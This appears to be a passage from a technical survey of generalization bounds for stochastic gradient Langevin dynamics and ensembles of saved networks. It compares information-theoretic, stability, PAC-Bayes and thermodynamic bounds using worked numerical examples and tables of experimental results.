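The expected gap is an average over training sets and the algorithm's random numbers. A guarantee for a single run is much weaker. Xu and Raginsky show that the gap exceeds α with probability at most δ if n is at least (2/α²)(I/δ + ln(2/δ)). At δ = 0.05, this condition multiplies the mutual information I by 20, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound does not divide the KL divergence by δ.

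### What one noisy step can leak

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, applied this inequality to SGLD. Suppose every minibatch gradient has norm at most L. Given the weights θₜ₋₁, the next weights are a known point, minus η times the minibatch gradient, plus Gaussian noise of variance 2η/β in each of d coordinates. The data enter only through the gradient, so the problem becomes one from communication theory, of how much a receiver can learn about a signal of length at most ηL that arrives with this much noise.

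The answer is the entropy of θₜ minus the entropy of the noise. Among all distributions with a given mean squared length, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, so the information in one step is at most

$$\frac d2 \ln\left(1+\frac{\eta^2L^2}{d\cdot 2\eta/\beta}\right) \le \frac{\eta\beta L^2}{4},$$

where the last inequality uses ln(1 + x) ≤ x. The chain rule for mutual information says that the information in the whole path is the sum of what each step adds, given the steps before it. With S for the sum of the step sizes, the path reveals at most βL²S/4 nats, and the gap satisfies

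$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R-r]\big| \le L\sqrt{\frac{\beta S}{8n}}.$$

The number of weights no longer appears in the bound. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) credits Pensia and colleagues with starting this line of work, which has since focused mostly on tightening the bound for SGLD.

The bound is very large at ordinary settings. With L = 1, β = n = 50,000 and η = 0.01, as in the earlier worked example, one step can leak 125 nats. After 10,000 steps, S is 100 and the total is 1.25 million nats, or 25 per training example. The resulting bound on the gap is 3.5, which is vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 would require stopping after eight steps or raising the posterior temperature to 1,250.

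The other assumptions are mild. The loss can be non-convex. The loss used to measure the gap can differ from the training loss, so the bound covers the error rate of networks sampled with log loss. Weight decay reveals nothing about the training data, because it depends only on the current weights. Minibatches can follow any sampling scheme that doesn't depend on the weights, including sampling without replacement. The gradients of a neural network's log loss can in general be arbitrarily large, but clipping them enforces a limit. Pensia and colleagues also treat a version of SGHMC that adds noise to both the weights and their velocities. For this version, the bound on the information doubles, so the bound on the gap grows by a factor of 1.4.

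### From the path to the ensemble

Pensia and colleagues let the output be any function of all the iterates. This works because, by the data processing inequality, a function of the path contains no more information about D than the path itself, so I(D; f(path)) ≤ I(D; path).

An ensemble of saved networks is such a function. For example, a rule that saves every hundredth network and averages their predictions uses only the path, so the gap of the ensemble's error rate is at most L√(βS/(8n)). This bound applies to the error of the combined prediction, not the average error of the members, and it holds for majority votes as well as averaged probabilities. It is the same whether the user saves 800 networks or only the last.

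The same is true of weighted ensembles, as long as the importance weights come from the path. Step-size weights with a schedule fixed in advance meet this condition. So do weights fitted on separate validation data, because those data carry no information about the training set.

The bound needs an extra term if the weights on the saved networks reuse the training data, as in the final step of contour sampling, where the user computes the full-data energy of every saved network. By the chain rule, the extra information is at most the entropy of these weights. For 100 weights, each rounded to one of 256 values, that is at most 100 × ln 256, or 555 nats, which is small next to 1.25 million. The theorem doesn't apply as it stands to the contour chain itself, because the chain's step direction depends on running estimates computed from minibatch losses, and these estimates aren't part of the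 path of network parameters. The same problem arises for pSGLD and SA-SGLD, whose noise depends on past gradients.

Two common practices also fall outside the theorem:

- **Warm starts.** The chain must start from a point that doesn't depend on the training set. A Bayesian deep ensemble starts from networks that an optimizer trained on the same data, and without injected noise the mutual information can be infinite. A user could train the starting networks on one half of the data and sample with the other half, in which case the bound covers the gap on the second half.
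- **Noise-free phases.** Cyclical SGLD omits the noise during exploration, so the bound for those steps is infinite.

The bound still holds for several independent chains, but the information their outputs could reveal about the training data adds up. With eight chains, the bound on the generalization gap is √8, or about 2.8, times as large, even though the ensemble probably predicts better than one chain would. The bound depends only on this information, so it doesn't account for errors that cancel across chains.

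### Changing one training example

Pensia's bound shrinks like 1/√n for a fixed β. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017) had already used uniform stability to obtain a rate of 1/n in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*. An algorithm is ε-stable if replacing any one training example changes its expected loss on any test example by at most ε. Its expected generalization gap is then at most ε.

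Ordinary gradient descent can be very unstable on a non-convex loss. If the weights come close to a ridge between two minima, a tiny change in the loss can send them down the other side. With Gaussian noise added, the weights can go either way, and the probability of each outcome varies smoothly with the loss.

Mou and colleagues follow two copies of the Langevin diffusion, one for each data set, and track how far apart their distributions move. They use the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the gradients of any two examples differ by at most L, replacing one example changes the full gradient by at most L/n. The squared distance then grows at a rate of at most βL²/(8n²). For a loss between 0 and 1, the loss difference is at most twice the square root of the squared distance, so

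$$\mathbb{E}[R-r] \le \frac{L\sqrt{\beta S}}{\sqrt2\,n}.$$

In the worked case this is 0.032, a useful bound, compared with 3.5 before.

That result is for full gradients in continuous time. With a minibatch of one example, the step uses the replaced example with probability 1/n, but then the gradient changes by up to L. The mean squared change is L²/n instead of L²/n², and a simple analysis returns the rate 1/√n. Mou and colleagues recover 1/n when the injected noise is strong enough to mask a single changed gradient, which needs

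$$\eta \le \frac{\ln 2}{\beta L^2}.$$

In the worked case, the step size limit is 0.000014, about 700 times smaller than the step size of 0.01. At that limit, reaching S = 100 would take 7.2 million steps. The theorem also allows an initial phase of larger steps, but each one adds 2/n to the bound, so the bound becomes vacuous after half a pass of such steps through the data.

This theorem bounds the expected generalization gap of the last network in a run. Each saved network is the last one of a shorter run, so the theorem also bounds the expected gap of every ensemble member, and therefore of the Gibbs predictor. It does not directly bound the gap of the vote.

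The second theorem in the same paper is a PAC-Bayes bound that holds with high probability over the training set. The prior is the distribution that the same noise and weight decay would produce without gradients from the data. Each step adds to the KL divergence in proportion to ηβ times the mean squared length of the actual gradient, so the main term no longer depends on the worst-case L. The rate is again 1/√n. Weight decay with coefficient λ also shrinks each step's contribution by a factor of e^(−λs/2) after a further diffusion time s.

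The fading is real, but it is far too slow to matter at Bayesian settings. With a prior variance of 1 and β = 50,000, λ is 0.00002, and a contribution takes a diffusion time of about 69,000 to halve. The run in the worked case lasts 100. An ensemble benefits even less, because a network saved early keeps whatever it revealed about the data at that time. (Bounds that stay finite however long the chain runs need other tools.)

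### Measured gradients in place of the worst case

The constant L is the weakest part of these results. It must hold for every weight vector the chain could visit, so it is the same for a network trained on correct labels and one trained on random labels, although only the first generalizes. Several groups therefore replaced it with quantities measurable during training.

**Gradient norms.** Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, combine stability with PAC-Bayes. They compare the network trained on all n examples with one for which a blank example, whose gradient is always zero, replaces one of them. With full gradients, that single example shifts the mean of each step by η/n times its own gradient, so the KL divergence it causes has a factor 1/n². Taking the square root gives a bound of order 1/n. For a loss between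 0 and 1 and minibatches of at most half the data, their theorem becomes, in the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}[R-r] \le \frac{4.06}{n}\sqrt{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \eta_t\, \bar g_t},$$

where ḡₜ is the average squared length of the single-example gradients at step t. Like Pensia's, this result covers any sufficiently regular function of the whole path, so it applies to an ensemble of saved networks, and with the better rate.

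The theorem again requires a very small step size, η ≤ 1/(100βL²), which is 0.0000002 in the worked case. The paper suggests relaxing this limit by taking L to be the largest gradient that actually occurs, which clipping can control. It also allows a limit 100 times larger, but the constant in the bound then rises about tenfold.

They tested the full-gradient version on 10,000 MNIST images with varying shares of random labels. More random labels led to a larger gap and a larger bound, and the two curves had similar shapes, although the bound was much larger. With correct labels, the gradients became much smaller late in training, so the bound nearly stopped growing. On all 60,000 MNIST images the bound was non-vacuous, but they stopped that run at 90% training accuracy, whereas SGLD ensembles reach 98% on this data set. They also point out that random labels are a hard test for a bound. A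 network that perfectly fits random labels from ten classes has a gap of 0.9, so any bound that is loose by a factor of two is vacuous.

**Gradient differences.** Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, improve the prior instead. Their prior sees all training examples except one, chosen at random, and also knows which examples are in each minibatch. At every step it forecasts the gradient. If the minibatch doesn't contain the held-out example, which is true of 499 steps in 500 when b = 100 and n = 50,000, the forecast is exact and the step costs nothing. Otherwise the prior substitutes the average gradient of the other examples for the missing one, and the error is

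$$\xi_t = \frac1b\left(\nabla\ell_{\text{held out}} - \text{average of the other gradients}\right).$$

Two Gaussians of variance 2η/β whose means differ by ηξₜ have a KL divergence of ηβ‖ξₜ‖²/4. Adding this up over the steps gives a generalization gap of at most about √(βSV/(8bn)), where V is the average variance of the single-example gradients, summed over all weights. The bound holds for any step size, and it has V/b where Pensia's bound has L². Because the proof compares the distributions of whole paths, the data processing inequality extends the bound to ensembles.

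Across several data sets and architectures, Negrea and colleagues found that these squared forecast errors were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norms. Their bound stayed non-vacuous for many more epochs than the PAC-Bayes bound of Mou and colleagues. It was tightest at small step sizes and high temperatures, but they note that SGLD has trouble reaching a very low training error with those settings.

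The table compares the four bounds in the worked case, with β = n = 50,000, S = 100 and b = 100 (Mou's theorem is for batches of one). L, ḡ and V are all set to 1, so the differences between the bounds come from their formulas rather than from measured values.

| Bound | Gradient quantity | Bound on the gap | Steps needed for S = 100 | Covers the ensemble's own gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensia and colleagues | largest norm | 3.5 | 10,000 at η = 0.01 | yes |
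| Mou and colleagues, stability | largest difference | about 0.04 | 7.2 million | no |
| Li, Luo and Qiao | measured norms | 0.18 | 500 million | yes |
| Negrea and colleagues | measured variance | 0.35 | 10,000 at η = 0.01 | yes |

Only Negrea's bound is below 1 at a step size that people use, but it is proportional to the standard deviation of the gradients, so it becomes vacuous once V exceeds 8. All four bounds grow like √β, so sampling at a posterior temperature of 0.01 makes each of them ten times larger than at temperature 1.

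Negrea's result builds on *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019), which replaces the information about the whole training set with the information about each example. For a loss in [0, 1], the generalization gap is then at most the average over i of √(I(zᵢ; A)/2), where zᵢ is the i-th example. This improves bounds on SGLD because an example used once per epoch can leak information only at the steps that use it.

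Wang, Gao and Calmon (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels*, start from the same inequality. Their bound depends on the variance of the gradients, shrinks at a rate of 1/n, and places no restriction on the step size. They concede that its values may be vacuous, but in their experiments the bounds followed the true generalization gap closely. The bounds were lower for true labels than for corrupted ones and fell as the networks got wider, as the real gap often does.

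Their bounds also shrink the contribution of examples that the algorithm used early, because later noise hides them. The rate depends on how well one step of noise can make two distant weight vectors hard to tell apart. In the worked case, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.00063 per weight, which is too small to do this for vectors a distance of 1 apart, so each step would multiply the earlier contributions by practically 1. As with weight decay, the shrinking improves the bound for the last network but not for an ensemble that includes early ones.

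Banerjee and co-workers used stability arguments to reach a similar result in *Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics* (2022). Their bounds have a 1/n rate and depend on differences between gradients instead of gradient norms. The bounds also cover noisy versions of methods that use only the sign of each gradient.

### Why long chains remain a problem

Even with measured gradients, the bound grows large when the chain samples well. Suppose a full-gradient chain has reached the Gibbs posterior near a minimum with curvature k in each of d directions. Each weight then has variance 1/(βk), and the squared gradient norm averages kd/β. Summing (β/4)·η·‖∇r‖² over the run gives Skd/4 nats, where S is the sum of the step sizes. The same run produces about Sk/2 effectively independent networks, so each one adds d/2 nats to the bound at any temperature.

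For K independent networks, the bound on the generalization gap is √(Kd/(4n)), where d is the number of directions in which the chain has settled. With 50,000 training examples, the bound is vacuous once Kd exceeds 200,000, so for an ensemble equivalent to 100 independent draws, it is informative only if d is below 2,000. Directions with very little curvature add less to the bound because the chain barely moves along them relative to their width, so d should be smaller than the number of weights in a large network. It is probably still far above 2,000 for any image network in this literature.

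The 1/n rate doesn't avoid this at β = n. If the model describes the data well, the single-example gradients have a mean squared length of about kd. Putting that into the full-gradient version of Li, Luo and Qiao's theorem gives a bound of order √(Kd/n) again. Path bounds work best for short runs, high temperatures and small networks, where SGLD ensembles are least interesting.

### An optimal rate for deep regression

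A small gap is useful only if the training error is also small. *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Ge, Huang and Wu, November 2026) bounds the excess risk of regression with ReLU networks. Excess risk is the test error minus that of the best possible predictor f*. The paper assumes that f* takes m inputs and has smoothness s (roughly, s bounded derivatives).

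The argument starts with a PAC-Bayes inequality. With high probability over the training set, and up to constant factors, the excess risk of a network drawn from SGLD's output distribution is at most

$$\text{approximation error} + \text{optimization gap} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The approximation error is the excess risk of the best network of the chosen size, and the optimization gap is how far SGLD's average training error lies above the minimum. The last term contains KL/n, while the earlier bounds contain its square root. This faster rate needs a Bernstein condition, which requires that when a predictor is nearly as good as f*, the difference between their losses has small variance. Squared error meets the condition under suitable assumptions, such as bounded predictions.

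The reference distribution is a chain with the same starting distribution and noise but no gradients, so the KL divergence between the two chains is at most (β/4)·Σηₜ·E‖gₜ‖², where gₜ is the minibatch gradient. Ge and colleagues bound ‖gₜ‖² by the number of weights p times the largest squared entry of gₜ. If G is the sum over steps of ηₜ times this largest squared entry, the last term is of order βpG/n.

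A larger network approximates f* better but makes this term bigger. The best compromise has p of order n^(m/(2s+m)), and the excess risk is then of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+m)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. That is the best rate that any method can achieve for such functions. With five inputs, s = 2 and 50,000 examples, p is about 400 and the rate is 0.008, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the optimization gap is at most p/n and that βG grows no faster than a power of ln n. Ge and colleagues say that controlling the gap is beyond the scope of their paper, and it may be the hardest part of the problem for a non-convex loss. The second assumption is hard to satisfy when β = n. If the largest gradient entry is 0.02, as for the single weight in the earlier example, and S = 100, then βG is 2,000. For a network of 400 weights, the bound on KL/n is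 then about 4, far above the rate of 0.008.

Ge and colleagues interpret the factor β as explaining why moderate noise helps generalization. The bound is consistent with that, but stronger noise also changes G and usually makes the training error harder to minimize, so the theorem doesn't show a net gain. In their simulations of sparse linear regression, the test error was lowest at β of about 3.3 with a non-convex penalty, but lowest without noise with a convex one. For networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, small and moderate noise gave test losses similar to those of noise-free training, and slightly lower in several settings.

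Those network results come from averaging the predictions of networks saved in the last tenth of training, whereas the theorem covers only the last network. For a convex loss, the theorem still yields a bound for the averaged prediction, because it can be applied to each saved network and, by Jensen's inequality, the risk of the averaged prediction is at most the networks' average risk.

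## Generalization bounds that do not grow with training time

Path bounds grow with S, the sum of the step sizes, because they measure how much information the whole trajectory contains about the training data, which is more than the current network alone contains. Once a chain has reached the Gibbs posterior, running it longer doesn't change the distribution of its weights, so the expected generalization gap of its current network stays constant. Bounds that stay finite for arbitrarily long runs therefore use the distribution of the weights at a single time.

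### Going through the Gibbs posterior

Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, bound the distance from SGLD to the Gibbs posterior, and then the gap of the Gibbs posterior itself. They assume that the loss (here including weight decay) is smooth, so its gradient changes at a rate of at most M. They also assume that it is dissipative, which means that for some positive m and a, every example satisfies

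$$\nabla\ell(\theta; x, y)\cdot\theta \;\ge\; m\|\theta\|^2 - a.$$

When the loss is dissipative with constants m and a, gradient descent always moves the weights back toward the origin if they are far from it. All the minima lie within a distance √(a/m) of the origin, but there can be any number of them. Adding weight decay with coefficient γ to a loss whose gradient norm is at most L makes the total loss dissipative, with m = γ/2 and a = L²/(2γ). Smoothness is a stronger restriction, and even the two-layer linear network violates it.

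Let θ be SGLD's network and θ* a draw from the Gibbs posterior G. The expected gap splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\theta)-r(\theta)] = \mathbb{E}[R(\theta)-R(\theta^*)] + \mathbb{E}[R(\theta^*)-r(\theta^*)] + \mathbb{E}[r(\theta^*)-r(\theta)].$$

The first and last parts are small if SGLD's distribution is close to G. For a constant step size, Raginsky and colleagues show that the Wasserstein distance W₂ between the two is at most

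$$\left(C_0\, b^{-1/4} + C_1\,\eta^{1/4}\right) S + C_2\, e^{-S/(\beta c)}.$$

The second term is what remains of the starting point. Its rate comes from a log-Sobolev inequality, which guarantees for every distribution ρ that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,G) \le \frac c2\,\mathbb{E}_\rho\left\|\nabla\ln\frac{\rho}{G}\right\|^2.$$

Along the full-gradient diffusion, the KL divergence to G falls at a rate of 1/β times the expectation on the right, so the inequality implies that the divergence shrinks exponentially. The first term is the error from finite steps and minibatches, and it grows with S. A user therefore has to choose a large enough S first, then a step small enough and a batch large enough to control that error. For a target accuracy of ε = 0.1, ignoring all constants, the conditions require a step size of 0.0000036 and a batch of about 280,000 examples, more than the 50,000 in the worked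 example.

The middle part, the generalization gap of the Gibbs posterior, does not depend on training time. Replacing one training example changes the gradient of ln G by β/n times the difference between two single-example gradients. If Δ is the root-mean-square size of that difference, the log-Sobolev inequality implies that G moves by at most cβΔ/n in W₂ distance. The gap is then at most a constant times βc/n.

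All of this depends on c, which contains the reciprocal of the spectral gap. The gap sets the slowest rate at which the diffusion loses its dependence on its starting point. Raginsky and colleagues give only one general estimate of that reciprocal, and it has a factor exponential in β + d, where d is the number of weights. A rough calculation shows why d appears. Under G, the mean squared distance from the origin is at most (a + d/β)/m. Over a ball of that size, a smooth loss can vary by about M(a + d/β)/m. Kramers' crossing time is exponential in β times the barrier height, so a barrier that high gives an exponent of about M(βa + d)/m. With M = m = a = 1, β = 50,000 and a million weights, the factor is about e^1,050,000.

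They call the estimate very conservative, and better ones may exist for particular losses, but they point out that exponential dependence on β is unavoidable when the loss has several minima. They suggest letting β grow only like ln n, which for 50,000 examples means a posterior temperature in the thousands.

### Comparing two runs at any time

The next results do not require the chain to reach G. *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (Farghly and Rebeschini, 2021) compares two chains whose training sets differ in one example. A minibatch contains that example with probability b/n. When it does, the chains can move apart by up to 2Lη, where L bounds the gradients. Otherwise both chains follow the same dynamics, and the distance between their distributions, measured in a suitable variant of the Wasserstein distance, shrinks by a factor e^(−η/C). The growth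 and shrinkage balance at a distance of about 2LCb/n, which does not depend on how long the chains run.

This argument treats each step as a short piece of diffusion. The actual algorithm takes discrete steps, which add an error, and the bound becomes

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R-r]\big| \le C'\min\left(S,\ \frac{(C+1)\,n}{n-b}\right)\left(\frac bn+\sqrt{\eta d}\right).$$

The paper sets the step size η in proportion to 1/(n²d) to get a rate of b/n that doesn't depend on the dimension. For 50,000 examples and a million weights, 1/(n²d) is 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The formula for C also contains exp(2βL²(M − λ)/λ²), where λ is the weight decay coefficient. With L = M = 1 and the worked example's weight decay of 0.00002, the exponent is about 2.5 × 10¹⁴. The constants become polynomial only when λ is at least M, which is enough weight decay to make the objective convex.

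Earlier stability bounds required bounded gradients. A second theorem in the same paper assumes only smoothness and dissipativity. The last factor then becomes b/(n√η) + √η, which diverges as the step size η goes to zero, the limit in which SGLD should be easiest to analyze. An older bound by Li, Luo and Qiao also stops growing with training time, but it contains a factor e^(4βC), where C here is the largest possible loss.

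Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, prove a bound that does not blow up at small step sizes. They compare the weight distributions that SGLD produces from two independent training sets. The KL divergence between these distributions, averaged over the training sets, is at least the mutual information between the data and the current weights. They show that each step multiplies this divergence by a factor slightly below 1 and adds a term that is proportional to the step size η and depends on how much the gradients differ between the data sets. Because the shrinkage per step is also proportional to η, the step size cancels in the long run, and the bound on the generalization gap is of order √(min(S, 1)/n).

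They also prove that a smooth, dissipative training loss has exponentially light tails under SGLD. This gives an information-theoretic bound for the training loss itself, such as the log loss, whereas earlier bounds of this kind needed a bounded or similarly well-behaved loss. However, the factor by which the divergence shrinks comes from the log-Sobolev constant of Raginsky and colleagues, so the constants have the same problem as before.

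Dadi and Cevher (2025), in *Generalization of noisy SGD in unbounded non-convex settings*, drop dissipativity. They run the same kind of comparison between two SGLD sequences and need only an isoperimetric inequality, which restricts the tails of the loss. They also obtain privacy guarantees that don't depend on the number of iterations, without strong convexity. The assumptions are weaker, but I don't expect the bounds to be numerically usable at β = n. A posterior with two deep, separate peaks has almost no probability between them, so the constant in its isoperimetric inequality is very poor, for the same reason that Kramers' crossing time is long.

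### A bound from the second law of thermodynamics

All of these bounds depend on how fast the chain forgets its past, which may be extremely slow for a non-convex loss at realistic temperatures. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky et al., 2025) proves a bound without such a rate, using only the fact that the KL divergence between a Markov chain's distribution and its stationary distribution never increases.

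The setting is the full-gradient Langevin diffusion with weight decay, with initial weights drawn from the prior π. The training log loss r drives the diffusion, and r₀₁ and R₀₁ are the training and test error rates. For a fixed training set, let ρₜ be the distribution of the weights at time t, so ρ₀ = π.

**The divergence from G never increases.** Suppose one copy of the chain starts from π and another from G. Both follow the same transition rule, so the transition probabilities cancel in the log ratio of their joint densities at times t and t + h, and the KL divergence between the joint distributions is KL(ρₜ‖G). Ignoring the weights at time t can't increase this divergence. The distribution at time t + h is ρₜ₊ₕ for the first copy and still G for the second, so KL(ρₜ₊ₕ‖G) ≤ KL(ρₜ‖G). Thomas Cover pointed out that this generalizes the second law of thermodynamics, which is the case where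 G is uniform.

**The partition function cancels.** By the definition of the Gibbs posterior, ln(G/π) = −βr − ln Z. Splitting ln(ρₜ/π) into ln(ρₜ/G) + ln(G/π) and averaging over ρₜ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\,\|\,G) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[r] - \ln Z.$$

By the first step, and because the chain starts from π,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\,\|\,G) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,G) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \ln Z.$$

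Adding the two removes the intractable ln Z:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\,\|\,\pi) \le \beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[r]\right) \le \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r].$$

The divergence from the prior is at most β times the amount by which training has lowered the average loss.

**PAC-Bayes does the rest.** Inserting this into the PAC-Bayes bound from the first section, with the best λ, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

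$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[R_{01}-r_{01}] \le \sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at any time t. The number of weights, the gradient norms and the smoothness of the loss don't appear. Strictly, λ has to be fixed in advance, so this form needs a cap on the average initial loss that holds before anyone sees the data. A slightly different PAC-Bayes theorem avoids this by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2√n/δ), which is about 9 instead of 3 for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

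### The bound at β = n

With two classes and a prior under which untrained networks output probabilities near one half, the initial loss is about ln 2. Ignoring δ, the bound at β = n is then √(ln 2/2) = 0.59. This bound is useless because guessing has an error rate of 0.5, and more data doesn't improve it because n cancels.

At β = n the KL divergence can be as large as n ln 2 nats, or one bit per training example. That is exactly enough to store a random binary label for every example, so a bound based on the KL divergence alone can't rule out memorization. In the worked case, n ln 2 is about 34,700 nats, still much less than the 1.25 million nats of Pensia's path bound.

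To bring the gap down to 0.1, β has to be about 0.029n, a posterior temperature near 35. With ten classes the initial loss is about ln 10, and the temperature has to be about 115. A cold posterior at T = 0.01 would have a bound of 5.9 in the two-class case. (A sharper bound for low temperatures uses samples drawn at several temperatures.)

The initial loss is also this small only if the prior has the right scale. Suppose every weight has a prior variance of 1, and the network has two hidden layers of 400 ReLU units, no biases and one output. For an input of norm 1, the output of an untrained network has a standard deviation of about 200, and the average log loss is about 80. A gap of 0.1 then requires a temperature of about 4,000. The usual initialization schemes avoid such a large initial loss by making the variance of each weight inversely proportional to the layer's width.

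### What the theorem requires

The second-law step also holds in discrete time, for any Markov chain with a fixed update rule, including SGLD with a constant step size and independently drawn minibatches. The next step needs a formula for the stationary distribution, which for discretized SGLD is known only in simple cases such as quadratic losses. Harel and colleagues note that bounding the difference between the stationary distribution and G usually brings back a dependence on dimension large enough to make the result vacuous. They suggest restoring the Metropolis test that SGLD omits, which would make G exactly stationary. The argument also doesn't cover the noise-free phases of cyclical SGLD, because they don't preserve G.

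**Matched prior and initialization.** If the chain starts from a distribution ρ₀ other than the prior π, the term KL(ρ₀‖π) is added to the numerator. Starting a million weights from a Gaussian with half the prior's standard deviation adds about 318,000 nats, which makes the bound vacuous for 50,000 examples. The added term is proportional to the number of mismatched weights, so the bound may still be useful if the mismatch is confined to one small layer. A warm start from a network trained on the same data makes the bound infinite, because a single starting point has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian.

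Splitting the data avoids this, as it does for the path bounds, if the user trains a network on the first half, centres a narrow Gaussian prior on it, and starts the diffusion from that prior. If networks drawn from this prior have an average loss of 0.05 on the second half, the bound at β = n is 0.16.

A chain can generalize poorly partway through a run even if neither its initial nor its stationary distribution depends on the training data. Harel and colleagues construct one whose generalization gap after one step doesn't shrink as the training set grows. Their theorem excludes this example because it requires the density ratio between the stationary distribution and the prior to be finite in both directions.

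The noise that shrinks the generalization gap also raises the training loss. Near a peak, samples have an excess energy of about Td/2, which also limits contour sampling. This corresponds to an average loss d/(2β) above the minimum, where d is the number of directions with appreciable curvature. At β = 0.029n with 50,000 examples, the excess loss is 0.035 for 100 such directions and 3.5 for 10,000, which is worse than not training at all. For linear regression, Harel and colleagues show that the noise does little harm when β is much larger than d and much smaller than n. Whether a large network has few enough directions with appreciable curvature is an empirical question.

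### Experiments on small networks

Harel and colleagues ran SGLD on three image data sets, after grouping the ten classes into two sets of five. They used a fully connected network with four hidden layers for the two MNIST-style sets and a network with five convolutional layers for SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. The last column is the training error plus the bound on the gap, at 99% confidence.

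| Data | β | Training error | Test error | Bound on the gap | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03n | 10.7% | 11.6% | 10.5 points | 21% |
| MNIST | 0.4n | 2.8% | 3.6% | 38.1 points | 41% |
| MNIST | n | 1.6% | 2.8% | 60.3 points | vacuous |
| MNIST | no noise | 0.01% | 2.3% | vacuous | vacuous |
| FashionMNIST | 0.03n | 10.0% | 10.9% | 11.7 points | 22% |
| FashionMNIST | n | 5.3% | 6.8% | 67.5 points | vacuous |
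| FashionMNIST | no noise | 2.5% | 6.8% | vacuous | vacuous |
| SVHN | 0.01n | 7.5% | 10.3% | 5.9 points | 13% |
| SVHN | 0.03n | 4.4% | 6.7% | 10.2 points | 15% |
| SVHN | n | 1.2% | 3.4% | 58.9 points | vacuous |

The networks do learn at temperatures where the bound is informative, but less well. On MNIST, lowering β from n to 0.03n quadruples the test error. At β = n the measured gaps are one or two points, so the bound is between 27 and 52 times too large. A user can calculate the bound before training, but a held-out set of 5,000 images, like the one used to choose the temperature, gives a margin of only about two points. These runs also used SGLD with a finite step, so the theorem for the continuous diffusion doesn't strictly apply to them.

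The effect of noise on test error was mixed. On FashionMNIST, noise at β = n shrank the generalization gap from 4.3 points to 1.5 and left the test error unchanged. In a synthetic task where the label was the parity of three out of 70 input bits, networks overfitted when β was n² or more and did better with β between 1.5n and 12n. The bound is vacuous throughout that range.

### From one time to a saved ensemble

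Path bounds cover any function of the training trajectory, including an ensemble's vote. The bounds in this section cover only the weights at a single time, so extending them to an ensemble of K saved networks requires an extra argument.

If the user fixes the saving times t₁, …, t_K and the weights w₁, …, w_K before seeing the data, the in-expectation bound carries over at no cost. Let ρ̄ = Σ wₛρ_{tₛ} be the mixture of the distributions at those times. The KL divergence is convex in its first argument, so

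$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\rho\,\|\,\pi) \le \sum_{s=1}^{K} w_s\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{t_s}\,\|\,\pi) \le \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r],$$

and the same PAC-Bayes bound holds for ρ̄. Step-size weights from a fixed schedule qualify. So do several independent chains, and unlike in the path bounds, adding chains doesn't make the result worse. But ρ̄ describes a Gibbs predictor that picks a saving time at random and then takes the network from a fresh run. The guarantee is an average over all the runs that could have happened.

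For the K networks that one run actually produced, Harel and colleagues have a second theorem. It replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of the largest ratio between ρₜ and π, which obeys the same second law. For one network drawn at a fixed time, the average initial loss in the bound becomes ℓ_max, the largest initial loss that any draw from the prior can have. Applying this to each network with failure probability δ/K and adding up the failure probabilities shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the run, all K networks satisfy

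$$R_{01}(\theta_s)-r_{01}(\theta_s) \le \sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\ell_{\max}+\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This union bound doesn't need the networks to be independent, and it adds very little to the bound. For 800 networks and δ = 0.05, the logarithm rises from 3.0 to 9.7. Since the inequality holds for every network at once, it also holds for any weighted average of their errors, even if the user chose the weights after looking at the samples.

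The difficulty is ℓ_max, which is infinite for the log loss under a Gaussian prior. Training with a loss that levels off smoothly at 4, for example, makes it finite, and a gap of 0.1 would then need a posterior temperature of about 200. Averaging over many independent chains avoids ℓ_max, because their average gap is close to its expected value. For M chains, Hoeffding's inequality gives an extra term of √(2 ln 20/M) at 95% confidence, which is 0.08 for 1,000 chains but 0.87 for eight.

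## Computing a test-error bound from samples at several temperatures

The second-law bound of Harel and colleagues depends on the loss of untrained networks, which is about the same for correct labels as for random ones. The actual KL divergence from the prior can be much smaller when the labels are easy to learn. Maurer and colleagues (ICML 2026) estimate this divergence from the training errors of networks sampled at a series of temperatures. Their bounds stay informative even for cold posteriors, but the computation includes a calibration step that nobody has proved correct.

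### The KL divergence as an area

Let r̄(γ) be the mean training error of networks drawn from the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature γ. Differentiating the logarithm of the normalizing constant gives

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\left(-\ln Z_\gamma\right) = \frac{1}{Z_\gamma}\int \pi(\theta)\, r(\theta)\, e^{-\gamma r(\theta)}\,d\theta = \bar r(\gamma).$$

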